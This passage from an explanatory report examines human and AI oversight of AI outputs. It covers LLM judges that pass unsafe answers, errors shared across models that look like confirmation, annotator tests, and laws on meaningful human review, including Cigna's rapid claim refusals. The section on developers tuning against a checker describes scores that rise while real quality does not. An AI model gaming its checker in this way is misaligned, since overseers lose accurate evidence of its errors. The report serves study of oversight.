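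The argument is plausible, but its evidence is uneven. It draws on programmers' self-reports, a study of brain activity in people writing essays, and research into overreliance. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as potential and did not test their remedies. One of these remedies, asking reviewers to commit to an answer first, did not help in the heart-sound trial. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start to pursue the measure instead of its purpose.

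If they are right, reviewers who approve everything don't keep their skills either. Doing some cases from scratch might help, and a blind audit already requires this. But an audit of 50 cases a month gives ten experts only five cases each, so most of their practice would have to come from elsewhere.

### A second AI as the checker

Organisations may hope to avoid these problems by using an "LLM judge", a language model that grades another system's output. How well these judges agree with experts depends heavily on the task.

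*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges' scores with physicians' scores on five clinical tasks. The best of three leading models agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with each other on three tasks, but less often on the other two (87% against 92%, and 84% against 95%). On one task, scored on a 19-point scale, Gemini agreed with physicians on 68% of answers, while Claude and GPT-5 agreed on only 28% to 30%. A much smaller model, trained for the study on two to 46 scored cases per task, matched or exceeded agreement between physicians on three tasks.

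A judge can agree well with clinicians on average and still miss dangerous errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an example of 100 notes, five of them unsafe. One judge approves everything, and another flags all five unsafe notes along with five safe ones. Both agree with clinicians on 95 notes, but the first catches none of the unsafe ones. Similarly, in an evaluation they cite of a decision-support system for children's medicine, LLM judges asked for a simple pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

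Other studies also found judges too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models assessed whether 50 answers were suitably cautious. Compared with clinicians, GPT-5.5 was too lenient on 16 answers and too strict on one, and the other three erred in the same direction. Judges are especially poor at noticing omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test where judges did little better than chance at telling a complete medical note from a copy with a fact removed. They improved somewhat when they had to check each fact from the conversation against the note.

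Giving an LLM judge better evidence can help a great deal. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) planted single errors, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped blood test, in 416 records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system. Six judges given only the agent's final answer flagged more than half of the correct records and could not distinguish them from faulty ones. When also given the agent's actions and the data it received, they flagged only 6% to 8% of correct records, and far more of the faulty ones. Adding the agent's reasoning made them worse at spotting wrongly reported clinical values.

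Together, the judges and a program that checked fixed rules against the full patient record caught 97% of the planted errors. They would probably catch a smaller share in daily use, because the rules covered much the same kinds of error that Ghafouri had planted.

### Errors that both models share

A checker is useful only where it is right and the first model is wrong. Suppose a second AI checks the 7,000 released outputs in the running example. If it catches 60% of the 100 errors among them, 40 remain. But if it makes the same mistake as the first model in 70 of those cases and catches 60% of the other 30, 82 errors remain. When two models acting as overseers both accept the same false claim, their agreement looks like confirmation to an outside observer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) calls this "false agreement".

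Shared errors appear to be common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to choose the same wrong answers, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Using a different type of model may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically for making decisions.

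Using a larger panel of models doesn't reliably improve agreement with experts. In the children's medicine evaluation, panels of several models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), models and specialists ranked clinical AI tools and generally agreed on which was best, but the full rankings from a panel of models were almost uncorrelated with the specialists' (average correlation −0.067).

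The problem grows if developers use the checker's verdicts to improve the first AI. They will tend to remove the errors the checker detects and leave those it misses, so the checker's scores may rise while real quality doesn't. In a study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, new instructions reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points as measured by one AI judge, but by only 13.1 points as measured by a judge from another model family. The same instructions also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

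A second AI can still be useful as a filter that sends suspicious outputs to a person. Experts then need to audit a random sample of the outputs that both models accepted, because any errors that both models missed will be among them.

### The alternative annotator test

Before letting a model stand in for human judges, an organisation can use the alternative annotator test, or alt-test. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed it to decide whether a model represents a group of human judges about as well as one of its members does. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 cases that they have all judged:

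1. Leave out one person, and on each case compare how well that person and the model agree with the remaining people.
2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the person's figure minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 20 percentage points when the people are experts.
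4. Repeat for each person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For example, three doctors and a model each judge 100 letters. The model does at least as well as the first doctor on 80 letters, and the doctor does at least as well as the model on 85. The five-point gap is well within the allowance, and 100 letters are enough for the model to win this comparison.

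Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of human judgements. Given suitable instructions, at least one model passed for nine of the ten sets, but results varied within a single task. For pictures of skin lesions, for example, every model they tested passed on colour features but did poorly on shape features such as asymmetry.

The standard test is poorly suited to finding rare errors. If only five of the 100 letters are wrong, a model that approves everything can do worse than a doctor on at most five of them, so it passes easily. Even if half the letters were wrong, it would still pass against doctors who each caught 60% of errors, because they would often disagree about the wrong letters, but it would fail against doctors who caught 90%. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for such unbalanced cases, and a stricter allowance would also help. Even so, the test measures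 agreement with people, so a model benefits from making the same mistakes as the doctors.

A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), works when different people have judged different cases, as often happens in a busy workplace. It repeatedly replaces one randomly chosen human judgement on each case with the model's and measures how much the group's agreement changes. In the usual set-up, the model passes if the test shows that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. The measure also corrects for chance agreement, so a model should gain less from approving everything. About 100 cases were often enough to run the test.

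Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 sets of judgements. The models passed in 35% of the combinations of model and judgement set with standard instructions, and in 47% with the best instructions for each combination. Success depended mainly on the task, so an organisation can't rely on a pass that someone else got on different work.

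## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Some laws require a person to take part in certain decisions whatever the error rates are, so an organisation may have to keep a reviewer even when it has good statistical evidence for removing one. The main European and American rules describe in some detail who that person must be, but none of them sets the share of errors that the person must catch.

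### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as amended to July 2026). The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

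Article 14 names automation bias explicitly. Developers must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on it too much. This is a weak safeguard, because general warnings seem to achieve little in experiments.

The article requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. It doesn't require a person to check every output, so a routing rule with a continuing audit might be enough for some systems.

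The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second person adds little if both find the same false matches convincing. Recital 73 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, so their mistakes may well be related. The two-person check also doesn't apply where it is disproportionate under EU or national law for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are among the areas where a false match can do the most harm.

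None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027. Another law firm, VdA, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices.

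### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan or benefit. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Europe's data protection authorities read this as a ban with three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Decisions that use health data need explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

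Article 22 doesn't apply if a person really makes the decision. The authorities' guidelines require that person to have a meaningful influence on the result, so someone who approves every score without examining it doesn't meet the requirement.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the article to companies that only supply a score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use when they decide on loans. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to insurers whose staff nearly always follow them.

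Data Protection Report (2019) describes early advice from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that decisions may legally count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. A company that reports 97% agreement to show that its AI is reliable is also providing evidence that its staff rely heavily on it. Careful reviewers would also accept nearly everything from an accurate system, so they need some record other than the acceptance rate to show that they assessed the outputs.

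In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for breaking Article 22 by deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings, without any human intervention. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber plans to appeal and says its policies include human reviews. A review after a driver has lost access to the app can correct a mistake, but the original decision was still made without a human.

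### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22 with more permissive rules. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions this way, provided they inform the people affected, let them respond, and allow them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

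The Act doesn't define "meaningful". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft published in March, proposes that the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
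- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions had no human involvement.

In the running example, the routing rule released 7,000 outputs without review. If each was a significant decision about a person, all 7,000 would count as solely automated under the draft, even though human review would have added slightly more errors than it removed. The organisation could still release them, but it would have to offer all 7,000 people the legal safeguards. An audit afterwards wouldn't change this. If the decisions used health data, the organisation would also need explicit consent or a specific legal ground.

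The final guidance may differ. In November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described it as forthcoming. The government can also decide by regulation that particular kinds of review do or don't count as meaningful. The Act requires much less of the intelligence services. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence the result. A process would apparently satisfy this wording even if the reviewer never used that opportunity.

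### Who may refuse care in US health insurance

US health insurance rules focus on refusals. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI or other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that judgement. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

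Federal rules are similar for Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. If an insurer expects to refuse all or part of a request as medically unnecessary, a physician or other suitable professional with expertise in the relevant field must review it before the insurer issues the decision. The insurer must base the decision on the patient's history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. In 2024 CMS told insurers that they could use an algorithm to help make these decisions, but not one that relied on a larger dataset instead of the patient's own circumstances.

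Neither rule requires a clinician to confirm an approval. This asymmetry makes sense if wrongly refusing care is much worse than wrongly paying for it. Suppose an insurer's AI recommends 10,000 refusals and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors and wrongly override 1% of correct outputs would reverse 60 wrong refusals and wrongly approve 99 requests. Wrong decisions would rise from 100 to 139, but most people would probably accept that increase in return for fewer wrong refusals.

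Courts are still deciding how much a clinician must contribute. In one lawsuit, families allege that UnitedHealth used its nH Predict algorithm to cut off care for Medicare Advantage patients. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, reports that the case has survived a major challenge and that UnitedHealth has had to hand over internal information.

### Cigna's signatures

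The best-documented dispute about formal review concerns PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system at the insurer Cigna. It checks bills for tests and treatments that patients have already had. The software compares the code for each procedure with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a company doctor, who can approve the refusal.

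*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported, based on internal records, that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused about 60,000 claims in a month. Former employees said the doctors didn't see patients' records.

At this average, few of the reviews could have been careful. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent all that time on three-minute reviews and approved the other refusals instantly, they would have carefully reviewed 2,000 claims, or fewer than 1%.

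Cigna (2023) disputes this account. It says that PxDx doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment, and that the software is neither AI nor an algorithm. The Cigna Group adds that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically, that its refusals make up less than 1% of all claims, and that doctors in Cigna's network should not bill patients for the refused amount. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna calls the allegation about review times inaccurate and says doctors could approve a refusal after looking at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information.

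This answer is partly fair. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a mismatch may be all a doctor needs to see, and a very quick refusal can be correct. But a doctor who sees only what the software has already compared can add little to the software's check. The 94% figure describes payments, so it doesn't show whether the refusals were right.

A signature on a refusal shows the patient which doctor authorised it, but the doctor may have signed without opening the file or being able to notice a mistake.

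Even a willing reviewer may not have enough time. Debby Day, a doctor, reviewed proposed refusals at Cigna for nearly 15 years (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*). She found errors in files nurses had prepared, including one that listed a mother as the patient instead of the newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day said her bosses warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. She had the authority and competence to override a refusal, but by her account Cigna penalised her for taking the time to review cases well.

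#### The state of the case

In March 2025 a federal judge in California ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over PxDx. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but allowed some claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to continue. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he let those claims continue because Cigna's own requirements called for a human doctor to evaluate whether care was needed. The patients' lawyers also rely on a California rule, older than SB 1120, about who may refuse care as medically unnecessary.

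The court has not yet ruled on whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. By August 2026, only two of the six original named plaintiffs remained. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes that arguments over whether they can represent other patients continue until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

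SB 1120 took effect after the refusals that Rucker and colleagues described. Because it covers "other software" as well as AI, an insurer today would gain little under it by arguing that a system like PxDx only sorts codes.

### How the tests compare

| Rule | Authority | Competence | Evidence the reviewer needs | Required record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Can override or stop the system | Understands its abilities and limits | Enough to interpret the output | For biometric matches, who verified them |
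| GDPR, Article 22 and guidelines | Can change the decision | Able to assess the decision | All relevant data | Degree and stage of human involvement |
| UK draft guidance | Can change the decision | Trained and qualified | Data and factors behind the decision | How the person was involved |
| California, SB 1120 | Makes the medical judgement | Licensed and competent in the clinical issue | Provider's recommendation, history and circumstances | Clinical reasons for a refusal |
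| Medicare Advantage | Reviews a refusal before it is issued | Expertise in the relevant field | History, recommendations and clinical notes | Specific reasons for a refusal |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review, although an insurer would struggle to argue that a doctor considered a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. The rules also don't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. California comes closest by requiring insurers to periodically review and revise their software's performance and outcomes to maximise accuracy. That duty covers the software, so an insurer could meet it without testing its clinicians.

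The AI Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily check this. An inspector can confirm that the software has an override button and that the reviewer attended a course, but neither shows that the reviewer would notice a wrong output. In the experiments with planted errors, doctors had authority, training and access to the case but still missed many of the errors. Reviewers' results on planted errors would be much stronger evidence of effective oversight, and organisations can collect them before any law requires it.

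### Blame and the right to contest

Critics argue that oversight duties give organisations someone to blame without improving decisions. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, cites research showing that such policies often fail to prevent harm or establish stable accountability. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody explains how to carry out or enforce the oversight the AI Act requires.

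The rules mostly place the duty on organisations. The Dutch authority fined Uber, the patients sued Cigna rather than its doctors, and the AI Act's oversight duties fall on developers and the organisations that use their systems. But an employer can still discipline reviewers, and a licensing board can ask a doctor to justify a signature, although Utah has limited this risk for Doctronic's physicians. Detailed legal tests can protect reviewers. If the law requires that they have the relevant evidence and real discretion, records of an impossible workload count against the employer.

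Supporters of oversight reply that review both reduces errors and protects a person's right to contest a decision. Under the GDPR, when an organisation relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their side and challenge the result. The ICO has quoted European guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision. Rijo adds that, since a ruling in February 2025, organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A patient who learns why an insurer refused a scan can then mention an earlier failed treatment, information the AI and the first reviewer may not have had.

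This is a good reason to keep people available, but it supports review on request more than a check of every output. However, review on request cannot replace checking before release. Suppose all 500 errors in the running example are wrongful refusals, 10% of the people affected contest them, and reviewers correct 90% of those cases. Reviewers would then fix 45 errors, compared with 300 under full review.

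Appeals are also a poor measure of how often an AI is wrong. The 90% "error rate" widely quoted from the UnitedHealth lawsuit is based on refusals that were reversed on appeal. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the rate among those who didn't appeal could be much lower. UnitedHealth could measure that rate by having independent clinicians review a random sample of the uncontested refusals.
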